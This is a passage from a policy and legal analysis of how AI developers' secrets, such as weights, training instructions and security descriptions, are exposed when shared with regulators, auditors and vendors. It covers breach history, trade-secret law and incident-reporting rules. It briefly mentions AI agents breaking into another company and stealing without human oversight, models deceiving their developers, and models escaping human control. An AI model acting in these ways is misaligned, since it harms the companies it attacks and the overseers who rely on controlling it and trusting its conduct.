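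Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see much more, including the inside of models, training processes and records of how developers make decisions. They also want auditors to examine how well developers protect their information, which would give auditors the same kind of knowledge the AI Office asked for in August. To reduce the risk, they suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, at the developer's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They would send the full audit report to the developer's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, which would create more copies of its contents.

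According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code of Practice includes a commitment to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions of a model, including versions with few safeguards, unless a similarly safe model is available. The developer can choose to provide this access through an API or by installing the model on the evaluator's premises. An installed copy carries the same risks as an early-access customer's copy.

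In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, who work for an outside organisation but do their testing at the developer. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who uses the developer's computers in the developer's building doesn't need a copy of anything. If a thief used that evaluator's stolen login to take the weights, the breach would be of the developer's systems, as it would be with a contractor's account.

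An embedded evaluator can still photograph a screen or remember a method, as an employee can. The arrangement is also only a pledge, so each company can decide how much its evaluators see, or withdraw the offer.

| Body | What it can get | Compulsory? | Security duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, including the AI Office | Documents; for tests, access up to source code, weights and whatever employees can reach | Yes, with fines | Adequate and effective cybersecurity; deletion when no longer needed |
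| Experts the Commission appoints | Whatever access the test requires | Yes | The same, plus security protocols that the Commission assesses beforehand |
| Outside advisers to a company under EU investigation | Normally the whole file, including other companies' secrets | Yes, once the company has received preliminary findings and asks | Terms set by the Commission; no sharing with the client |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Yes, for large developers | Access to internal-use reports only for staff who need them; protection from intruders |
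| Auditors under Illinois law | Evidence for the audit, from 2028 | Yes | Depends on the law's detailed rules and the audit contract |
| CAISI | Models for testing, before and after release | No | Its agreements and general federal rules |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models for testing, some without safeguards; details of safeguards | No | Its agreements and general government rules |
| Private auditors | Whatever the contract allows | Usually not | The contract |
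| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the developer shows them on its own systems | No | The developer's own rules and their contract |

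## Does giving secrets to regulators make theft more likely?

In May 2025, John Villasenor told a US House subcommittee that government files on AI developers' security would help foreign hackers steal from those developers. Helen Toner argued at the same hearing that Congress could protect trade secrets and still learn what it needed to know about advanced AI. In August 2026, the AI Office requested the kind of information Villasenor had warned about when it asked developers how they protect their models from theft.

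### Villasenor's argument

Villasenor's example was the October 2023 executive order on reporting security measures. His argument has four premises:

1. Reporting rules create government databases about AI companies.
2. Those databases attract hackers who work for foreign states.
3. The hackers would probably get in.
4. Descriptions of the companies' defences would then help the hackers break into the companies and copy their trade secrets.

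The government had revoked the order in January 2025, so he was warning against future rules of the same kind, whether federal or state.

He made the point more strongly at the hearing than in his written testimony. According to the hearing record, the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), he called such databases "essentially a target list for cyber espionage" and said that they "would get hacked". He had written only that hackers would have "a strong chance of succeeding". The written claim is easier to defend, because nobody can be certain that hackers will breach a database that doesn't exist yet.

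Even if every premise is true, the added risk could be small, because the probabilities multiply. As an invented example, suppose hackers have a 20 per cent chance of stealing the government's file on a developer, and having the file raises their chance of stealing the developer's secrets from 10 to 15 per cent. Reporting to the government then adds one percentage point to the risk of theft (20 per cent of five percentage points). A developer with weights worth billions of dollars might still consider that increase too large.

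The argument can also be made without its last premise. If the file itself contains a trade secret, the thief has no reason to go on to target the developer. Villasenor wanted strict limits on compulsory disclosure of trade secrets for this reason, even where the government promises to keep them confidential. A promise that keeps officials from releasing a file doesn't stop a hacker from copying it. This version of the argument applies to the EU form that describes a model's training method, but much less to California's summaries of risk.

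### What a reporting rule puts in the file

Mandatory reporting does create a collection of reports, so the first premise is correct to that extent. How much a thief could gain from stealing them depends on which companies must report and what they must disclose.

The 2023 order would have covered few models at first, because it applied only to those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. No model had reached that threshold by September 2024, according to *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024). But a short list of the most advanced models would also help a spy choose targets.

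McKernon and colleagues want governments to keep a register of advanced models, and point out that governments already keep sensitive registers in other fields. US laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must tell the government which ones they hold, who has access to them, and how they secure them. Villasenor objected to something similar. The United States has therefore accepted this kind of risk before, though that doesn't show that the files are safe.

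Hank Johnson, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked Villasenor whether Congress could write disclosure rules that avoid trade secrets. Villasenor said it was possible in general but probably depended on the industry. So he objects to broad rules, and much of his disagreement with Toner is about how narrow a useful rule can be.

### The theft of US personnel files

Villasenor claims that the hackers would succeed and cites a single precedent, the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which the government disclosed in 2015. OPM held the background checks of people who had applied for security clearances. SecurityWeek (2016) reports that the attackers were believed to be based in China.

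The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) dates the first known intrusion to July 2012. In March 2014 an outside party alerted OPM to an intruder. OPM monitored the intruder, who meanwhile copied documents about the systems that held the background checks. Dark Reading reports that OPM forced this intruder out in May but that a second one was still inside. The second had logged in with a contractor's credentials, according to CBS News.

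OPM didn't notice the second intruder until April 2015. By then the thieves had taken background checks in July and August 2014, 4.2 million personnel records that December, and the fingerprints of 5.6 million people in March 2015, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). The stolen background checks contained data on about 21.5 million people.

The OPM breach is good evidence that foreign hackers will go to great lengths to steal a large government file, and that they can succeed. It is weaker evidence that they would probably succeed against another agency, because people remember OPM for the size of the failure, and we can't tell from one famous failure how many agencies have kept similar files safe.

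OPM's defences were also poor. The committee's report concluded that basic precautions, such as more than one layer of authentication, could have significantly delayed the theft or perhaps prevented it, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack*. A regulator that took those precautions would be a harder target, but OPM hadn't taken them even though it had every reason to know its files were valuable to spies.

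The committee's Democrats put more weight on weak security rules for government contractors. The second intruder used a contractor's login, which supports their view. The personnel records were in a data centre belonging to another department. A regulator therefore shares access to its files with other organisations, and a developer may have no say in which organisations those are.

Agencies that collect companies' confidential documents, such as medicines and financial regulators, are more comparable to an AI regulator than OPM, whose files were about people. Even so, a foreign state that wanted millions of background checks would probably also want to know how OpenAI guards its weights.

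### The breach of the European Commission's cloud account

The European Commission's breach in March 2026 involved the institution that now has the strongest powers to collect developers' secrets. The attackers got in through Trivy, the security scanner whose altered version also led to the Mercor theft. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, published an account of what happened:

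- **19 March:** The attackers obtained a key to the Commission's account with Amazon Web Services. The Commission had installed the altered scanner through normal software updates. The attackers began looking for more credentials the same day.
- **24 March:** The Commission's security staff received alerts about possible misuse of the account and unusually heavy traffic.
- **25 March:** The Commission secured the key and notified CERT-EU.
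- **27 March:** The Commission announced the breach.
- **28 March:** ShinyHunters, an extortion gang, published about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data, or 340 gigabytes when unpacked.

The account hosted public websites and is not reported to have held AI developers' secrets. The stolen data concerned as many as 71 clients of the Commission's web-hosting service, including at least 29 other EU bodies. Investigators confirmed that it included names, usernames and email addresses. It also included nearly 52,000 files related to outgoing emails, most of them automatic notifications. The gang claimed to have confidential documents and contracts too, and CERT-EU was still examining the websites' databases when it published its report.

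A Commission spokesman said its "internal systems were not affected", according to Bloomberg Law's *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026). OpenAI used similar words after the Mixpanel breach, but the Commission controlled the hacked cloud account, whereas OpenAI didn't control Mixpanel's systems.

The breach could have been worse, because the stolen key also carried rights over the Commission's other cloud accounts. The attackers attached a new key to an existing user to avoid detection. CERT-EU found no sign that they had moved into the other accounts. The case shows that outsiders can get a powerful credential from the Commission and use it for five days before anyone raises an alarm, though it would be wrong to cite it as a theft of regulatory files.

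The case doesn't support the idea that regulators' databases attract hackers. The altered scanner stole credentials from whoever ran it, and nothing in CERT-EU's account suggests that the attackers chose the Commission for its files. It isn't clear whether the group that altered the scanner passed its access to ShinyHunters or ShinyHunters only handled the extortion, according to Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026).

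If hackers can get into a regulator by accident, any developers' secrets in its files are at risk even when no spy has thought of looking there.

### Would a stolen description help a thief break in?

The last premise has the least evidence, but the OPM breach provides some. The intruders copied manuals and other documents about the computer systems before they took the records, which suggests that they thought the documents would be useful. Nextgov lists the manuals as the earliest of four thefts.

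But those intruders were already inside OPM's network when they took the manuals. A thief who steals a regulator's file on Anthropic still needs a way into Anthropic's systems. The second OPM intruder got in with a contractor's credentials, and the published accounts don't show that the intruder needed the manuals. The group that used Mythos reportedly combined leaked information about Anthropic's web addresses with a contractor's existing access. In both cases the information was probably most useful to somebody who already had a login.

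How much a regulator's files would help a thief depends heavily on how detailed they are. Anthropic says publicly that it holds a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, so a thief would learn nothing new from a file that recorded only this. But a thief would save months of work with a file that listed which employees can open the weights, how much data can leave the building before an alarm goes off, and which weaknesses the company hasn't fixed.

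McKernon and colleagues accept that a register can contain sensitive information, and they recommend that the government collect only what it needs. Their proposed register would include a model's size, a general description of its architecture and a description of the security standards that protect it, but not its weights. Even this fairly modest proposal includes security information, which Villasenor worried about most.

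A regulator that only needs to know which models exist could leave that entry out. A regulator that has to check security needs more detail than the entry gives, because the name of a standard doesn't show whether a developer's weights are safe.

In her 2026 testimony, Toner gave three examples of thefts of AI companies' secrets: the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum, the thefts by a Google employee, and the Mercor breach. None involved government files. That is weak evidence against Villasenor's view, because regulators held few of these companies' secrets at the time. The record will be more informative after the AI Office has held developers' documents for several years.

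### How much risk another recipient adds

Giving secrets to a regulator adds one more recipient to what may already be dozens, and each recipient adds to the risk of theft. If each one independently has a 2 per cent yearly chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 18 per cent with ten recipients and about 45 per cent with thirty. The 2 per cent figure is only for illustration, since nobody has published a reliable breach rate for the recipients of AI developers' secrets.

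On these numbers, if a developer with ten recipients adds a regulator, its yearly risk rises from about 18 to about 20 per cent. Villasenor could fairly answer that a regulator is a more attractive target than an ordinary vendor. If the regulator's own risk were 10 per cent, the developer's total risk would rise to about 26 per cent.

The calculation assumes that breaches at different recipients are independent. That assumption is false when recipients share software, as the breaches at Mercor and the Commission showed.

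Suppose that all thirty recipients use the same tool, and that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that attackers tamper with it and get into all thirty. Each recipient also has a separate 1 per cent risk. Any single recipient still has a risk of about 2 per cent, but the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 27 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent if the recipients' risks were all independent. The chance is lower because some breaches happen together, which leaves more years without any.

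However, the bad years are much worse. The chance of losing all thirty recipients' files in one year is at least 1 per cent with the shared tool, whereas it would be negligible if the breaches were independent. The developer may also use the tool, and could then be dealing with a breach of its own systems while its vendors and regulator are reporting theirs.

Counting recipients also leaves out what each one holds. Suppose one of the thirty has a copy of the weights, and its theft would cause the developer 1,000 units of harm. The other 29 hold summaries, and the theft of each would cause one unit. If each recipient has a 2 per cent risk of a breach each year, the expected annual harm is 0.02 × 1,000 + 29 × 0.02, or about 20.6 units. The table compares two ways of reducing it.

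| Recipients | Chance of at least one breach a year | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| All thirty | 45% | 20.6 |
| Without ten of those that hold summaries | 33% | 20.4 |
| Without the one that holds weights | 44% | 0.6 |

Dropping ten minor recipients makes breaches much rarer but reduces the expected harm by only about 1 per cent. Taking back the single copy of the weights reduces it by about 97 per cent, even though breaches happen almost as often. The number of recipients matters more when they all hold the same valuable file, as with LLaMA.

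### Most filings contain no weights

This arithmetic supports Toner's view that governments have little need for the most valuable trade secrets. Regulators mostly collect documents, which a thief can't run like a stolen model. Toner also said in 2026 testimony that developers shouldn't be able to use trade secret protection as an excuse to withhold information about serious risks.

She also separates three audiences. Developers can publish information that would do little harm if a rival had it. They can send the government the results of national security tests, such as whether a model could help someone attack computer networks or build a biological weapon. For more sensitive material, an independent auditor can check a developer's claims while the developer keeps control of most of the information.

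This is a strong reply to a general claim that regulation exposes trade secrets to theft, but a weaker one to Villasenor's own example, because a description of security measures is neither a model nor a training method. Toner's list includes developers' reasons for thinking that their precautions are good enough. To explain those reasons fully, developers might have to describe how they prevent theft, although she allows for removing especially sensitive details.

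The European Commission can also demand more than the reports Toner describes, including access to source code and weights. If it ever took copies of the code or weights, it could no longer support its case by comparing a document with a model.

### Whether a review can make theft less likely

Villasenor considers how a regulator's file could help a thief but leaves out how an outside review could prevent theft. A reviewer may find an account with too much access or a server that nobody has updated, and the developer can then fix it.

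*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines the case for having outsiders check whether developers follow their own safety policies. It notes that banks and cloud companies, which have strong reasons to care about security, routinely let private firms review their security. Employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they haven't reported to senior managers. People also tend to do better work when they expect an audit.

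The same paper also discusses the risks. A reviewer can learn how a company's security works, then store the notes carelessly. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at publicly traded companies between 2000 and 2020, or about 12 a year. Calculating what share of outside parties caused an incident would require knowing how many had access. The count also doesn't separate reviewers from other outside parties. The paper's conclusion that the benefits may outweigh the risks is a judgement rather than a measured result.

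A regulator's review improves security if it reduces the risk of theft by more than the chance of losing the file it produces multiplied by the help that file would give a thief. In the earlier invented example, the regulator's file added one percentage point to a 10 per cent risk of theft from the developer. If the review also led to repairs that cut the original risk to 8 per cent, the total would be 9 per cent, and the developer would be safer. If the repairs cut the original risk by only half a point, the total would be 10.5 per cent, and the developer would be worse off.

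A regulator that collected descriptions of developers' security but lacked the staff to assess them would create all of the risk that Villasenor describes without doing anything to reduce the risk of theft.

Developers could also get much of the benefit by hiring a private reviewer and sending the government nothing, which is a good argument against collecting detailed files by default. But a developer can ignore a private reviewer's advice, or choose a reviewer who is unlikely to give unwelcome advice, while a regulator may be able to require the repair.

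### Auditors compared with employees

At the hearing, Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, asked whether the biggest danger was that a rival would hire a company's employees. Villasenor said that was one of many risks, which also include hacking. Toner said staff moving between companies is one of the biggest ways AI secrets leak.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defends giving auditors more access, arguing that suitable contracts, controlled premises and technical restrictions could reduce the risk from auditors to about that from employees. Employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on practical knowledge, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

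Comparing auditors to employees is persuasive when the auditors work under the developer's supervision. If 1,000 employees can see a secret and ten equally trustworthy auditors join them, the number of people who could leak it rises by 1 per cent. It would be odd to accept the risk from the employees but consider the small increase intolerable. Nuclear inspections are a precedent for letting outsiders into sensitive places. Casper and colleagues mention that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities.

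The comparison has two problems. Employees depend on the developer for their pay and shares, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that developers may find it harder to make auditors follow the rules unless the law helps. The comparison also considers only people's loyalty. A regulator's database is a separate copy on a separate network, and intruders can copy it even if every official is loyal. The reply therefore works well for inspections at a developer's offices but does little to answer Villasenor's point about databases.

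### What oversight is worth

Even if reporting makes theft somewhat more likely, a government might reasonably accept that risk. Toner argues that private companies are building a technology of great strategic importance and that the government can see very little of their work. The companies themselves say their models might soon escape human control or help amateurs carry out attacks with biological weapons. A government that learns of such a danger only when a company chooses to announce it may have no time to respond.

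McKernon and colleagues add that a register would let officials see which models a rule applies to and whom to call in an emergency. They say it could also allow lighter rules, since a government that knows little about a technology may be tempted to regulate all of it.

Villasenor values these benefits less. He told the subcommittee that he doesn't regard AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and that existing laws already cover many of its harms, such as discrimination in home loans. Someone who agrees with him should want a regulator to hold very little information, because it would be of too little use to justify even a small risk of theft. But people who share Toner's concern could still want the reports, even if they accept all of Villasenor's premises.

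The two witnesses disagreed less about compulsion than this suggests. When Massie asked Toner whether collaboration between developers and the government should be compulsory, she said "most likely not", although she wanted the government to expand and fund it. US policy has since moved in that direction. According to a hearing transcript published by Tech Policy Press, President Trump signed an executive order in 2026 that called for developers to voluntarily give the government early access to advanced models.

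## Legal consequences of a theft from a recipient

When a thief takes a developer's secret from a vendor, customer or regulator, the developer needs to know whether the law still protects the information, whether anyone has to pay for the loss, and whom it must tell. Statutes settle some of this. There seems to be no published court decision about the theft of a leading AI developer's secrets from a recipient, so parts of the answer come from applying general legal rules.

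### Does the information remain a trade secret?

US federal law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The developer is the owner, so a court would look mainly at what the developer did, not at how the recipient lost the file. Measures can be reasonable even if they failed to prevent a theft, since otherwise the law would protect only secrets that had never been stolen.

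Sharing a secret with a vendor doesn't end its legal protection if the vendor has a duty to keep it confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses a secret to people without such a duty loses the right to it. A confidentiality agreement creates the duty and usually limits who may see the information and what they may do with it.

A signed agreement is weaker evidence that a developer took reasonable measures if the developer ignored how the vendor behaved. Scale AI kept some of Google's confidential manuals in documents that anyone with the link could open. If Scale did this without Google's knowledge and against its instructions, Google could argue that its own measures were reasonable. That argument would be much harder to make if Google's staff had used the same links for months.

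Checks on vendors therefore have legal as well as practical value. A developer can show a court that it reviewed the vendor's security, sent only the files the job needed and asked for proof that the vendor had deleted them. The statute doesn't specify how many steps are enough, and a court would probably expect more care with model weights than with a list of tax questions. EU law has a similar test. Under either test, Mistral's watermark would help it show that it had tried to protect the model that leaked in 2024, though its chief executive's remark that it had distributed the model "quite openly" would weaken its case.

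Publication threatens the secret's legal status more than theft does. If one gang holds the stolen file, or has sold it to one buyer, its contents may still not be generally known. The developer can then sue the buyer as well as the gang, if the buyer knew or had reason to know that the file was stolen.

If the file spreads widely, the information stops being a trade secret. The thief is still liable for the damage, but a competitor that had nothing to do with the theft may be free to use the information. A file that was online for an hour on an obscure page may still be unknown to competitors, whereas the Claude Code files had spread across GitHub within hours. Copyright can still prevent others from copying leaked code, but it doesn't protect the ideas in it.

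Losing one secret this way doesn't mean losing the others. Villasenor points out that companies that give away a model's weights usually keep the training data, code and methods secret, and still rely on trade secret law to protect them. Those secrets should also stay protected after a leak of the weights. Anyone who downloaded Mistral's model could run it, but the file didn't contain the data or code Mistral used to train it.

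### Secrets in government files

The main US legal authorities on trade secrets held by the government concern what an agency may deliberately disclose and have little to do with hacking.

In the *Ruckelshaus* case, Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides so that it could sell them. Congress then changed the law to let the agency disclose some of the data. Monsanto argued that this took its property without compensation, which the Constitution forbids. The Court ruled that this depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute had promised confidentiality, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. A company had no such claim if it submitted data knowing that the agency could disclose it. The law firm Baker Botts concludes in *When Algorithms Meet Regulators* that companies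 shouldn't assume an agency will keep their information secret unless a statute or an explicit promise protects it.

The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential business information. Lower courts had required proof that releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for government data on shops' sales. The Court held that information is confidential "at least where" its owner keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether information given without an assurance is also confidential, and Villasenor wants the government to give AI developers an express assurance.

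An appeals court added in 2023 that general promises of openness don't cancel an expectation of confidentiality, according to Baker Botts. That should reassure AI developers, which often promise transparency in general terms.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal personnel to disclose trade secrets, but only if the disclosure is "not authorized by law". A new law requiring transparency about AI might therefore authorise disclosures that the Act would otherwise punish. Existing disclosure laws differ by agency. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency may reveal pesticide formulas, but the Food and Drug Administration may not reveal how companies make drugs. The Act covers CAISI's staff but not state officials in California or the staff of the European Commission.

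These rules do little for a developer whose file a hacker steals from an agency. The agency hasn't decided to release anything, and nobody has requested the file. Prosecutors could use the Trade Secrets Act to charge an official who sold the file to a competitor, but the Act wasn't written to punish one who forgot to update a server. An assurance of confidentiality still helps indirectly, as evidence that the developer took reasonable measures to keep the file secret when it handed it over. The information should then remain a trade secret unless the thief publishes it.

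### Who pays?

The thief is the most obvious source of compensation. Stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government, or for the commercial gain of anyone other than its owner, is a federal crime, and since 2016 owners have also been able to sue in federal court. A lawsuit is useful against a rival company or a former employee with assets in the United States, but much less useful against an anonymous gang or a foreign intelligence service.

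The developer also has to describe what it lost. Villasenor notes that a growing number of courts require the initial complaint to identify the secret with "particularity". A judge can restrict who reads the details, but the developer must still know which files the thieves took. After a vendor's breach, it may have only the vendor's account to rely on.

A claim against the vendor would normally rest on the contract. The developer would have to show that the vendor broke a promise and that this caused a measurable financial loss. A theft alone doesn't prove that a vendor broke a promise of reasonable security. Mercor could argue that the attack came through software that thousands of companies trusted. If the reports of a stolen credential are right, a customer might reply that Mercor should have replaced its credentials sooner.

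The amount would be even harder to prove, since no rival is publicly known to have used the stolen files. Many commercial contracts also cap damages. If a hypothetical vendor charges $20 million a year and its contract limits damages to one year's fees, the developer can recover at most $20 million, even if the stolen instructions cost $200 million to develop. Some contracts set a higher cap, or none, for breaches of confidentiality. The terms that Mercor agreed with OpenAI, Anthropic and its other customers are not public.

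Mercor would probably struggle to pass the cost on to the makers of LiteLLM or Trivy, because licences for free software usually exclude liability for damage. The vendor or its customer therefore tends to bear the loss.

The people known to have sued Mercor are its contractors. They accuse it of collecting, monitoring and sharing workers' data in ways that broke privacy and labour laws, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, a summary the OECD labels as AI-generated. Any money they win will compensate them for the misuse of their data and won't cover any developer's lost training instructions.

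No developer is publicly known to have sued, but some may have asked for compensation privately. A developer that still needs the vendor's data has good reason to settle quietly, and its contract may require private arbitration.

### Suing a government body

No one can sue the US government for damages without its consent. It has consented to many negligence claims, but not to claims about decisions that involve policy judgement. An agency could argue that dividing a limited security budget is such a decision. A claim like Monsanto's would also be difficult after a hack, because the government didn't choose to take or disclose the information. The federal Privacy Act lets individuals, but not companies, sue over some mishandled records.

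A developer might have a better claim if an agency promised in a binding contract to protect a model or a file, because the developer could then sue for breach of contract. Developers that share voluntarily can ask for such terms, but those that file compulsory reports usually can't negotiate.

The EU must compensate people and companies for some damage its institutions cause. Its courts require a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects the claimant, and proof that the breach caused the damage. A developer could rely on the Commission's duty under Article 78 to have adequate cybersecurity, but the word "adequate" leaves the Commission a lot of discretion. If several recipients held the same file, the developer might also be unable to prove which one the thief stole it from.

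People hurt by a stolen model might sue the developer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them no new right to sue. According to the New York State Senate, the Act also leaves a large developer free to argue that someone else was responsible, such as the customer whose machine the thief broke into.

### Who must report the theft?

The table applies four sets of rules to two thefts. In the first, a thief copies a leading model's weights from a customer's machine. In the second, a thief copies a developer's training instructions from a vendor. All four put the duty on the developer.

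| Rules | Weights stolen from a customer | Instructions stolen from a vendor | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No report unless someone is killed or injured, with a possible exception | No report | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | No report unless the regulator adds a rule | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act alone | Unsettled, unless serious harm follows | Probably no report | Without undue delay |
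| EU Code of Practice, for its signatories | Report, though some wording is unclear | Probably no report, but unsettled | Five days |

### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report every "critical safety incident", and it lists four kinds (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The other three kinds are harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer.

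A developer that discovers the theft of its weights from a customer therefore doesn't have to report it to California immediately, however dangerous the model is. The customer's control of the machine makes no difference, because the definition doesn't depend on where the theft happened. If the thief uses the model a year later in an attack that injures someone, the developer may have to report the theft then. The law doesn't specify how directly the theft must have led to the injury.

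SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, this rule doesn't cover a theft of weights until somebody has been hurt, because the theft isn't a critical safety incident before then. A developer that expected the thief to attack could still call the police, but this rule wouldn't require it to.

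A theft by an AI agent might be an exception. The category for catastrophic risks includes the loss of more than $1 billion of property in a single incident where a leading model commits a theft or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Property can be intangible, so it could include model weights. Such a theft is conceivable, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. If an agent copied weights worth over $1 billion, lawyers could dispute whether the owner had lost property it still had. A fall in the value of the developer's shares wouldn't count, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

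None of the four categories covers the theft of training instructions. A vendor could lose every instruction that a developer had ever sent it, and SB 53 wouldn't require either company to tell the state.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's definition almost word for word. The main difference is New York's shorter deadline. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) will give a developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A large developer that fails to report risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. The deadline and penalties apply only if the theft is reportable.

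New York's regulator might extend the reporting duty to thefts that have hurt nobody. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets it consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. A developer could object that the legislature deliberately limited the duty to thefts that cause death or injury, and the text doesn't settle the point.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that developers should have to report the theft of a model even when it has caused no harm. They note that Illinois uses the same definition as the other two states, and that under a law limited to serious harm, officials mostly receive reports of what they would learn anyway. An early report would give the government time to look for the thief and prepare for an attack.

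A detailed report of the theft would be another sensitive file for hackers to steal, so the developer could first send a notice stating only which model was stolen and when. The thief already knows both. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice of this kind when a full report would interfere with handling the incident. The developer could send the details later, after it or its customer had fixed the weakness.

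### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*). The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025).

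The theft of weights from a customer fits this definition badly. The developer has arguably suffered serious harm to its property, but a person who copies a file hasn't made an AI system malfunction. Recital 115, an explanatory passage (Springlex, 2024), refers to incidents that result from the "development or use of the model", and copying a model is neither developing nor using it. Using the stolen model to shut down a hospital would fit much better. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents (2025) doesn't help, because it leaves out general-purpose models.

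*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of model weights. The five days start when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a customer that waits a month to tell the developer delays the report by a month. A developer can prevent this by setting a notification deadline in the customer's contract.

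A signatory that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that a theft without further harm isn't a serious incident, because under the glossary the AI Act's definitions override any competing reading of the Code. But that argument would leave the Code's express reference to stolen weights with little purpose, and signatories are supposed to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing severe risks. A cautious signatory would report within the five days, especially as a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing under the Code.

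The glossary also defines exfiltration as access to or transfer of weights from "their secure storage". If a customer had left the weights on an unprotected server, the developer might claim that no secure storage existed. The AI Office is unlikely to accept that claim, because it would excuse developers from reporting the most careless losses. The Code's security duties also continue until the developer securely deletes the weights or makes them public, which suggests that the duties don't end when a customer receives a copy.

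It is less clear whether the reporting duty covers the stolen training instructions. Exfiltration includes a model's "associated assets", which the glossary doesn't define. The phrase could cover instructions used to train an existing model, though the deadline is for reporting the exfiltration "of model weights". Instructions for a model that doesn't exist yet are even harder to describe as its assets. The duty also applies only if the model's involvement led to the breach, directly or indirectly, and a model plays no part when someone steals a document from a vendor. A signatory would therefore probably have no duty to report the vendor's loss, but the AI Office could reasonably read the text more broadly.

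A signatory that reports an incident must give the dates, the harm, the chain of events and its response so far. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Developers that haven't signed are bound only by the Act's vaguer duty to report "without undue delay".

### What the recipient must report

A customer or vendor may have to report its own breach under other laws. European privacy law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the authorities, according to HSF Kramer. NIS2, an EU law on cybersecurity in important sectors, requires a warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. NIS2 applies even if the thief took no personal data. A customer in one of those sectors might therefore have to report a theft of weights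 even if the developer had no clear duty to do so.

If a thief steals both contractors' passports and a developer's training instructions from a vendor, privacy laws may require the vendor to report the loss of the passports but not the loss of the instructions.

### Whether anyone must tell the public

The two state laws and the AI Act do not require a developer to announce either theft. Reports to California and New York are exempt from state public-records laws. California's office will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents every year from 2027, and New York's from 2028. If California passes a report to a federal agency, the Freedom of Information Act could apply to that copy, and the *Argus Leader* test would help determine whether the agency could withhold it.

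Companies with publicly traded shares have wider duties. US rules adopted in 2023 require them to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risks, according to Intelligize's *When “We’ll Lock It Up” Stops Working*. As adopted, the rules also gave a company four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it was material, meaning important to investors. The rules cover systems that a company uses as well as those it owns, which could include a vendor's platform. They less clearly cover a theft from a customer's own data centre. A theft that was material to Anthropic might also not be material to Google's parent company, which is much larger.

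Even when a developer has no duty to announce a theft, SB 53 and the RAISE Act prohibit it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If thieves had taken a dangerous model's weights from a customer, the developer could truthfully say that nobody had breached its own systems. Neither law specifies whether that statement would still mislead the public about the risk.

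## Sharing without handing over copies

When a developer lets outsiders check a model, deeper access helps them find more of its faults but also gives them more to leak or lose to a thief. The developer can ease this conflict by letting them use a secret without keeping a copy of it.

### What examiners gain from deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which only lets an examiner query a model, isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so failing to find a fault is weak evidence that none exists. The examiner also can't test a safety filter separately from the model behind it. The model may be able to answer every question that the filter blocks, and a thief who stole the weights would get the model without the filter.

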